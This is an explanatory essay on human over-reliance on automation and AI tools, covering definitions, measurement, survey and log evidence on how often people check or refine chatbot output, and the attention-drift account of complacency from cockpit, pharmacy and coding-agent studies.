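# Why people accept automated output without checking or refining it

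## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance on automation means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, or using the tool when one should not. Psychologists and engineers have studied it for more than forty years, first in control rooms and cockpits and more recently among users of language models, AI systems that write text or code on request.

In a typical case, a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. Within seconds, it replies that the lease requires sixty days' written notice and cites the clause number. She writes to her landlord that evening without asking again or checking the clause in the lease.

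If the lease requires sixty days, she has saved some time and lost nothing, but if it requires ninety, the same conduct counts as over-reliance. The usual definition depends on the outcome and ignores how careful the person was. By that definition, someone who never checks a tool that happens to be right never over-relies, while someone over-relies if they check carefully but miss a silent error, meaning a mistake that nothing in the output or its visible tests reveals.

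### The vocabulary

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as both adopting wrong output and handing over tasks that a person should have kept. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Experiments mostly study the adoption of wrong outputs, which researchers can count. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring a tool's output when it is right.

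Both words describe behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match behaviour. Lee and See explain in *Trust in automation* (2004) that an operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. A person in a hurry may also rely on a tool she doubts. Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an output and how often such outputs are right. Someone who trusts a tool more or less than its record warrants is badly calibrated.

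Two older terms, automation bias and complacency, describe how a person works with a tool, whatever the result. Automation bias is using a tool's advice as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than some standard requires, so calling someone complacent is justified only if the standard is reasonable. If the standard required people to verify every sentence a chatbot gives them, nearly everybody would be complacent.

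She could have checked the chatbot's answer or refined it, but she did neither. Checking means testing whether an output is correct, by reasoning, by running it or by comparing it with another source. Here, it means reading the clause. Refinement means changing the request or the output over several rounds to get a better result. If she had asked the chatbot to draft the letter to her landlord, then to make it shorter and then to make it friendlier, she would have refined it twice and still had the wrong date. One request can serve both purposes, as when she asks for the exact wording of the clause and compares it with the lease. But people who do a lot of one may do little of the other.

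Some evidence for that comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, which looked for both behaviours in 9,830 conversations for its *AI Fluency Index*. When a conversation produced a document, a program or another finished object, users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to refine than in other conversations, and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. The second figure may overstate how much less they checked, since the company cannot see users run a program or show a draft to a colleague. In the interview study *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), users also described refining and checking as separate tasks. They rephrased requests and broke them into pieces to get a usable answer, then checked elsewhere whether it was true.

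### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission. For example, a tenant makes this error if she is wrongly advised to give sixty days' notice instead of ninety, and does so. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented.

An error of omission leaves no such trace, because the person fails to act rather than following a bad instruction. Suppose the tenant asks whether her lease contains anything unusual, and the chatbot doesn't mention that the lease renews automatically each year. She never looks for such a clause because the tool didn't prompt her to. Lee and See describe a much larger case, in which the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted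 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

People overlook things even without an automated aid, so an omission alone doesn't show that the aid was to blame. In *Automation*, a study for NASA, Linda Skitka gave the same tasks, with the same events, to people with and without an automated decision aid. She found that the omissions came from having the aid and that a general tendency to complacency did not explain them. The aid also modestly improved performance on all the events where it made no error, so the overall score alone could have hidden the harm.

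### Counting over-reliance

In a hypothetical example, a tool answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly. A user accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| User rejects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and the person checking them accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that she accepts, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that she rejects, which is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. If she replaces all four rejected answers with correct ones, she finishes with 92 right answers. That looks like a success because the tool alone got 90, but she still accepted eight of its ten mistakes.

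The final score becomes a more misleading guide to over-reliance as tools improve. Under the same assumption, the number of errors left is the number the tool made multiplied by the rate of over-reliance, here 10 × 0.8 = 8. If she used a tool that was right 99 times in 100 and stopped checking it altogether, her over-reliance would rise to 100%, but her final score would also rise, to 99.

A user with well-calibrated trust may correctly believe that a tool is right nine times in ten and still not know which answers are wrong. She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, a term they use separately from calibration for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

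The rate at which people follow a tool (96% in the example) is also a poor measure of over-reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they override it only when it is wrong.

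To measure over-reliance, researchers split results by whether the tool was right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases that one side could lose for not responding, with or without an AI assistant's recommendations. Wrong recommendations misled some reviewers on points that unassisted reviewers got right. These errors were few and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them, but they could still harm the parties affected.

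Splitting results by whether the AI was right can also lead to too strong a conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI model's two leading candidate answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. The paper interprets the gap as a sign of over-reliance. But accuracy on the second group did not fall, and failing to help people is a less serious problem than misleading them.

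To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered alone. Suppose the user in the invented example had written down her own answers first. On the ten questions where the tool was wrong, she had four right answers, of which she kept two and gave up two. On the other six, she had already made the same mistake as the tool. A stricter measure uses only the four questions she first got right. She gave up two of those answers, so her over-reliance is 50% instead of 80%. The six shared mistakes are excluded because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the tool agreed from the start.

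The field has not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the broad approach, ten used the stricter one, and two measured whether the tool's influence had helped or harmed the final decision. Published percentages can therefore differ widely because of the choice of measure rather than the users. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on teams answering questions with AI help, the over-reliance rate was 1.7%, counting only the cases in which a team had begun with the right answer. The same teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. When several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

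The stricter measure may well find less over-reliance than ordinary use would show, because it has people decide before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. Deciding first makes people do the task themselves, which the tenant with the lease didn't do. Interface steps that make users think before they can accept an answer are known as cognitive forcing, and designers use them to reduce over-reliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments also recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no stake, and that could make the measured over-reliance higher.

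All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A reply may be half right, and a user may keep its structure, throw out two claims and ask for another version rather than simply accept or reject it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the final draft, tracking reliance across a whole conversation, and planting errors to see who catches them. Where no answer is plainly correct, they propose defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not getting the outcome one wanted. This last proposal seems the weakest, since a person can follow sound advice and still get a bad outcome through bad luck.

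### Where the ideas came from

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which describes industrial plants and flight decks where designers considered human operators unreliable and automated as much of their work as they could. Operators kept the tasks that designers could not automate, and also had to monitor the machine and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge argued that people cannot effectively monitor an automated system. Even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not monitor a system well when it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing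 what they are.

Even a fully alert operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant installed it to decide faster and on more information than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

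Not all of this applies to the tenant, who could have settled the matter in a minute by checking her lease. It applies much better to the programmer who receives several thousand lines of code from an agent, a language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself and returns the finished work. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades after Bainbridge's paper, concluded that the ironies remained although technology had become faster and more reliable.

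In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that later work builds on. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Even an alarm that catches every fault and misfires on only one normal reading in a hundred will give about a hundred false alarms for each true one if faults occur once in ten thousand readings, and operators learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's over-reliance may begin with a designer's or manager's decision.

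### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why people don't check automated output, and their explanations point to different remedies. One view is that attention is limited and drifts away from tools that usually work, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Another is that a ready answer replaces thinking. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. A third view is that skipping the check is a sensible way to save effort, because most answers are right. A fourth is that people misunderstand where the tool fails and what they need to do when using it.

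Warren and colleagues sort the common remedies into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand the system. These two groups cover the second and fourth views fairly well but leave out the other two. All four views can be true, for different people or different tasks, but each makes a testable prediction.

| Why the answer goes unchecked | Remedy this predicts | Result that would count against it |
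|---|---|---|
| Attention is limited and drifts | Fewer competing demands, or better cues | People with nothing else to do and a clear cue miss just as many errors |
| A ready answer replaces thinking | Steps that force thought before acceptance | People who must think first accept just as many wrong answers |
| Checking costs more than it seems worth | Cheaper checks, or higher stakes | People check no more when checks are easy or errors expensive |
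| People misjudge the tool | Better information about the tool | People who know where the tool fails rely on it there all the same |

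## How often people check or refine what a tool gives them

People settled for a tool's first response long before chatbots were widely used. *Real life, real users, and real needs* (Jansen, Spink and Saracevic, 2000) analysed 51,473 queries that 18,113 people sent to Excite, then a major search engine, in March 1997. It found that 67% of users typed one query and never changed it, 19% typed two, and about 14% typed three or more. Excite showed ten results per page, and 58% of users never opened the second page.

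Those who did revise a query usually changed very little. In about a third of the revisions they swapped one or more words and kept the query the same length. The average query had only 2.2 terms, compared with roughly 7 to 15 in earlier studies of library and commercial databases. People also revised their queries much more often in those databases, so they don't stop at one query with every tool.

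None of this shows that Excite's users were careless, since someone who finds the university homepage they wanted at the top of the list has no reason to search again. Jansen and colleagues wondered whether users were satisfied, thought a few answers were good enough or got tired, and concluded that they could not tell from the logs. The logs held only the time, an anonymous user code and the words of each query, so they can't be used to distinguish a user who opened five results and compared them from one who believed the first. A page of search results also made comparison easy because it listed ten sources at once. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and a user who wants a second source has to ask for it or look elsewhere.

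### Refinement in chatbot conversations

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* found refinement in 85.7% of the Claude conversations it studied, but its sample included only conversations with several exchanges. The figure is therefore not a share of all use, and it doesn't show that Claude users are more persistent than the users Jansen and colleagues studied, who included people who typed a single query.

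The correction could be large. If half of all conversations end after one reply, refinement would occur in about 43% of all conversations, and if four in five end there, it would occur in about 17%. The sample also covers only one week in January, which Anthropic dates to 2026 in its main text and to 2025 in a footnote. The company expects that its users were disproportionately early adopters already comfortable with AI.

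Anthropic got these figures by having a language model record whether each of eleven behaviours occurred in each conversation. One request to shorten a letter therefore counts the same as ten rounds of revision. Conversations with refinement contained an average of 2.67 of the other ten behaviours, compared with 1.33 in those without it. Users who refined were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to notice that Claude lacked some context.

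Anthropic advises users to treat a first answer as a starting point. The correlation only weakly supports this advice, though the advice may still be good. Longer conversations give each behaviour more chances to appear, and someone with a difficult problem will probably refine and question more. The company says it does not know whether one behaviour causes another.

The study's own data give a reason to doubt that refining by itself leads people to check. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced a finished object, users refined more but checked facts less than in other conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, but 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context.

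Users may see no need to question polished work because it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual precision matters less for some of these tasks, such as designing an app's layout, than for a legal analysis. Checks made outside the conversation may also explain part of the drop, at least for programs, because people normally run a program to use it.

### What people say about checking

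Surveys can capture checks that people make outside the chat. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. They used an open question to ask whether people checked what AI gave them, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 valid replies, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said they always check.

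The 75% is probably too high. It includes the 28% who broadly answered "yes", which could mean every time or once last month. Respondents had also just been asked how often AI makes mistakes, both overall and of five particular kinds, which would make it a little embarrassing to admit to never checking.

Many of those who check had previously found an error in the tool's output, such as a reference that did not exist. Others were responsible for the result. They did not want to send a client something wrong or look stupid in front of colleagues, or their employer required them to check. A few said they would double-check anything, whether a person or a machine had written it.

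Some of the people who didn't check used AI only for entertainment or for things that did not matter much. Others trusted it, either because it had usually been right or because they believed it could draw on the entire internet. Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew. Others used AI to save time and thought checking would defeat the purpose, and one blamed laziness. Only 2% of all respondents said that AI never makes mistakes, and many disliked messages reminding them that it does.

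Several of these answers fit the view that skipping the check is a sensible way to save effort, and the belief about the entire internet fits the view that people misunderstand the tool. But asking people for their reasons is likely to favour those two explanations, because people whose attention had drifted, or who had let the tool's answer replace their own thinking, might not have noticed and so could not report it.

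About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues worry about this rule because it fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. The rule may also be hard to unlearn. Someone who checks only the answers that look odd never finds out about the errors that looked right, and the mistakes she often does find may persuade her that she knows when to check.

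A much larger survey seems to contradict the 75%. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Of these, 32,352 were workers (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*).

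The survey's 66% is less striking because it includes everyone who did not answer "never" when asked how often they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Of all those who replied, 24% answered "rarely" and 42% answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". An employee who checks 199 answers out of 200 could truthfully answer "rarely" and be counted in the 66%, and could also truthfully have told Kelley and colleagues that she checks.

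The Melbourne survey also asked about five careful habits, such as verifying the accuracy of output before using it. On average, 48% of employees said they did these things most of the time or always, 47% said rarely or sometimes, and 5% said never. The survey's results support both the claim that two-thirds of employees use AI output without evaluating it and the claim that 95% engage with it critically at least sometimes.

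The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think it may still understate careless use, because respondents like to present themselves well. Students admitted to more careless use than employees did. Of those who use AI in their studies, 76% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, again counting those who had done so rarely.

Employees with AI training reported both more careful and more careless use of AI. They were more likely than others to engage critically most of the time or always (53% against 40%), but also reported more "complacent and inappropriate" use (63% against 46%). Gillespie and colleagues found that using AI more often did not fully explain the latter difference. The "complacent and inappropriate" category includes hiding one's use of AI and uploading company data as well as leaving output unevaluated, so it does not measure checking alone. Even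 so, people who have learned to check output may still skip it when they are busy.

Asking about particular tasks avoids some of these problems. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information in their jobs) who used AI at work at least once a week. The workers gave 936 usable examples of real tasks they had used AI for, and said they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59%.

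Critical thinking here also includes setting a goal and rewriting a prompt, so the figure is not a rate of checking. The researchers had shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying a piece of code, to help them recognise it in their own work. These examples may have led people to report more of it.

Participants' descriptions of what they did are more informative than the 59%. Of the 319 participants, 114 (36%) described comparing an answer with an outside source. For example, a nurse compared a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 (7%) described looking up the sources the tool had cited. In 25% of replies to the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people mentioned comparing the output with other sources. People who did not mention such a comparison may still have made one, but these figures are well below the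 75% who say they check.

Participants were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with a halving of the odds, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with a rise of about 30%. These correlations don't show whether the confidence in AI was misplaced, since people may have thought less critically about tasks that AI does well.

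Participants also explained why they had not thought critically, or what had made it difficult. They mentioned trust in the tool most often (83 of 319), while 55 mentioned trivial tasks and 44 mentioned a lack of time. Another 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they did not know the subject.

Difficulty in improving a response came up almost as often as trust (72 of 319). One woman's colleagues had criticised a document that ChatGPT helped her write, and she did not know how she could have improved it. A logged conversation that stops after one reply may therefore come from a satisfied user, or from someone who can see that the answer is poor but does not know what to ask for next.

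### What counts as a check

People who truthfully say they checked a tool's output may have done very little checking. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected accounts in the summer of 2025 from scientists who write code, nearly all in the United States. Each scientist described one task and how they had judged the AI's work. Of the 506 accounts analysed, 470 (93%) mentioned at least one way of evaluating the output. This is much higher than the figures from the other surveys, but respondents were asked how they had determined that the output was acceptable, which assumes that they had done so.

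| What the scientist reported doing | Share of accounts | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% | The code runs but calculates the wrong thing |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% | The result is wrong but plausible |
| Read the code | 19.4% | The reader does not know the function well enough to see the fault |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% | The code fails only on cases unlike the known one |
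| Ran automated tests | 2.8% | No test covers the faulty part |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% | The reviewer makes the same assumption |

These shares are probably too low, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote down. Someone who described looking at a graph must have run the code that drew it, but did not count as having run it unless they said so.

Running the code is the most common check and one of the weakest. If a scientist asks for code that merges two tables of patients, and the code enters some patients twice, it will still run without an error, but every average will be slightly wrong. Running the code works much better as a check for debugging, where the aim is often to make an error message disappear. It was the only check in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, compared with 26 of the 121 about preparing data, where mistakes can easily stay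 hidden. One respondent, who usually reviewed code only after seeing that it worked, admitted, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

The scientists who reported more kinds of checks were no more confident in their ability to evaluate the output (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). So when a colleague says she is sure that the AI's code is right, her certainty may reflect her opinion of the AI, or of herself, more than how she tested the code.

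Most of the scientists in this survey used ChatGPT, and only seven named the coding agent Claude Code as their main tool. An agent can run its own code and fix the errors before returning it, so its users learn less from seeing the code run than these scientists did.

### What logs, surveys and experiments can each show

Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot her one question, then takes out the lease and reads the clause. The chatbot company's log would show one question and no sign of checking. A survey would count her as someone who checks, if she remembered doing so. It would also count her if she had only glanced at the first page, since people's sense of how much they check can differ from what they do.

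Watching people work avoids both problems but is slow. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, recorded the screens of 16 academic researchers who spent half an hour using language models on tasks from their own research and explaining their work aloud. The authors waited until afterwards to reveal their interest in checking. None of the participants working with Google's Gemini used its built-in double-check function, which few people would think to mention in a survey. But a sample of 16 researchers can't show how often the public checks, and having to explain each step to an observer may make people more careful than usual.

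In experiments, researchers know which answers are wrong, which they normally don't when they use logs, surveys or observation. They need to know this to tell whether an unchecked answer did harm, or whether a check caught the mistake it should have caught. Experiments can measure what share of wrong answers people accept under certain conditions, and whether a change to the tool reduces that share. But participants usually work on a task that someone else has chosen, so experiments cannot show how often people meet wrong answers in a normal week or how many of them they would bother to check.

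Refinement is common once a conversation is under way, but these figures don't show how many conversations get that far. Checking appears to be rarer, especially against anything outside the tool, and it is much harder to observe because people often do it on paper, in another browser tab or in their heads. None of these surveys or logs measures the share of AI answers that people check, so any single percentage for "people who don't check AI" is suspect.

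## First view: attention is limited and drifts from reliable tools

A pharmacist fills prescriptions while customers queue and the phone rings. A program compares each prescription with the patient's other medicines and shows a green tick if it finds no dangerous combination. In her first week with the program, she reads the list of medicines herself before looking for the tick. A year later she looks only at the tick, though she never decided to stop reading the list.

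According to the attention account, people accept automated output without checking it when they have more to watch than they can watch at once. They attend to whatever seems to need attention, and a tool that keeps working seems to need very little. The pharmacist could miss an error without being lazy or believing that the program never makes mistakes. The account's main appeal is that it can explain why conscientious and skilled people miss errors.

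### Monitoring with and without other work

This view predicts that people will monitor a tool well when they have nothing else to do and badly when they are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer, over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

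For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

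People who were able to catch the failures therefore stopped catching them once they also had to fly the aircraft. The effect of constancy is more surprising, because a routine that keeps changing is harder to predict and so should be harder to work with. But each change may have given participants a reason to look at the routine again.

The sessions were no longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display, so they don't show that people can monitor well for a whole working day, even when monitoring is their only task. The experiment does show that attention drifts quickly when people are busy with other tasks.

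### How the habit forms and survives

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain how such a lapse can become a habit. The pharmacist's case follows their model. She has competing tasks and the program has worked well for her, so her attention moves from the list of medicines to the customers. One day the program fails to flag a dangerous combination, and she doesn't notice it either.

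Whether she changes depends on what happens to the patient. If the patient collapses at the counter, she will probably read every list for months. But if the patient is unharmed, or falls ill weeks later and no one makes the connection, the day looks to her like any other and gives her one more reason to trust the tick.

Suppose the program misses one dangerous combination in every 10,000 prescriptions, and one miss in ten does harm that somebody traces to the pharmacy. She would learn of a mistake about once in 100,000 prescriptions. If she fills 200 a day, that is once in 500 working days, or roughly every two years. On all the other days, not reading the list saves her time and appears to do no harm.

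Failures that people notice seem to have a strong effect on them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. They found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of good performance did. If that holds generally, one visible mistake can undo a good deal of misplaced trust, and unnoticed errors are dangerous partly because they leave that trust intact.

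*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if attention is the problem, since a skilled pilot may read an instrument better than a beginner but still can't look at two at once. The review also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects teams as well as individuals.

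That conclusion may be a little too pessimistic about training. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Letting trainees see a tool fail may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

Some researchers dislike the word "complacency" because it can imply that operators are at fault for sensible behaviour. The limited-attention model doesn't depend on that judgement, since it requires only that people are busy, the tool is usually right, and nobody reports mistakes back to them.

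### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared how people cope when an automated aid gives bad advice and when it gives none. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, and participants who had it were faster, more accurate and reported less workload than a group that worked without one from the start. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one aided group and gave the other a wrong diagnosis.

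When the aid disappeared, participants took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. A wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more, which they attribute to automation bias.

One likely reason is that when a diagnosis is missing, people can see that they have to work it out themselves, while a wrong diagnosis looks just like a correct one. By this reasoning, a chatbot that says it can't find the notice period does the tenant much less harm than one that gives her the wrong number of days.

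The comparison works less well for errors of omission in chatbot answers. If a tenant asks for a list of the unusual clauses in her lease and the chatbot leaves one out, nothing in the list shows that a clause is missing, so she gets no more warning than she would from a wrong answer.

### More complete automation and rarer practice

Tools also differ in how much of a task they take over. An aid for avoiding aircraft collisions might show the pilot all nearby traffic, show only the most threatening aircraft, suggest a choice of manoeuvres, or order a climb. Wickens (2021), in the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this range to trees of different heights. A taller tree falls harder, and similarly a tool that does more of the task helps more when it works but does more harm when it fails.

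The talk describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, which is difficult to steer because the operator has to combine the views from three cameras. Some participants steered by hand, others steered along a line on the screen that marked the correct path, and a third group had an autopilot that followed the line for them. Everything worked during training and the first six trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, which led the arm into a table, and the hazard alarm also failed.

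Participants with the autopilot performed best while the system worked and worst when it failed. The guiding line gave much of the benefit with very little of the harm when it failed, perhaps because its users still had to watch where the arm was going. Wickens explains that people look less at a process when it is automated, and understand its current state less well because they no longer act on it themselves. He also reports that the link between more automation and poorer awareness across studies is weak, and does not prove that the loss of awareness causes people's failures.

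Third, people forget how to do the task. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 engineering students used an aid that diagnosed faults in the life-support system. For some students it only gave the diagnosis, for others it also recommended repairs, and for the rest it carried out the repairs once they agreed. When the students later had to work without the aid, those who had done the repairs themselves controlled the system better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs controlled it slightly worse.

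The same experiment shows a limit to the tree analogy. Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 6, 7 and 5 students in the three groups of 14 followed it, with no significant difference between the groups. Students who handed over the repairs lost some practice, but they weren't more likely to believe the aid. This may be because all three versions presented the diagnosis in the same way.

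Most research behind the analogy comes from laboratories, so it's less clear whether the pattern holds for experts doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no trade-off. They concluded that the trade-off model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

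In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the model, which they had based on 18 earlier studies. They pointed out that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the automated support kept working. A working aid should help operators deal with a broken valve, so their good performance is weak evidence of how they would do if the aid itself failed. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch with the process as automation increased. The objection about the valve seems right, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the model. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether experts suffer from the effect.

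### Programmers working with a coding agent

Coding agents automate far more than a guiding line does, since they write the finished program. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check such work. They gave six short programming tasks to 36 people who knew at least basic Python, with an agent that wrote code directly into their file. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it was visibly broken, with a failed automatic check and a comment describing the problem. In the remaining two it contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch.

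Participants had to pass these checks before handing in their work and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much each member of a gym-like business owed, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and a refund of the same size would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

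Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking them whether the code was ready would have revealed little.

If attention drifts from reliable tools, a visible failure should make people more attentive for a while. The results fit this, though not strongly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to make them less attentive again.

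Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more caught error would have doubled the detection rate. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants caught the refund error 75% of the time, but only 8% noticed that another program wrongly merged classes when one began exactly when the previous one ended. The gap between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 remained statistically significant after adjustment for difficulty. Overall, however, participants caught about 40% of silent errors both before and after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the short-lived effect as suggestive, which seems right.

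Feedback had a clearer effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been correct, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to make an additional check, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may come from practice, but it is what the 2010 model would predict when people learn about the errors they missed.

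Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agent's mistakes, perhaps because using an agent mostly shows them the mistakes that are easy to see.

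If programming skill protects people, losing it would make agents harder to supervise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents in this way and cites studies in which sustained use of AI was associated with weaker skills and less vigilance. It also warns that experts over-rely on AI when they work slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write code in a language she doesn't know. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment felt that their own coding skills were already "getting rusty".

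### When the answer is right in front of the user

Much of this evidence seems to have little to do with chatbots. A pilot has to fly while monitoring the automation, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has nothing else to do and is looking straight at the reply. Judging by the 1993 experiment, people in that position should be good at catching errors.

Chatbot users accept output without checking it partly because they are often busy with other things. The tenant is also packing, arranging a van and trying to get her deposit back. Among the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me*, one scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another gave the agent instructions, did something else and came back only to inspect the result. A third said of careless use, "If I am really busy, I might not even realize". But others had chosen to pay less attention because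 the task didn't matter much, rather than letting their attention drift.

A person can also read an answer closely without checking the evidence for it. Even if the tenant reads the chatbot's reply three times, she won't find the mistake, because it is visible only in her lease and nothing in the reply gives her a reason to look there.

Some people look at the evidence and still miss the mistake. When the life-support aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the readings were not too difficult to interpret.

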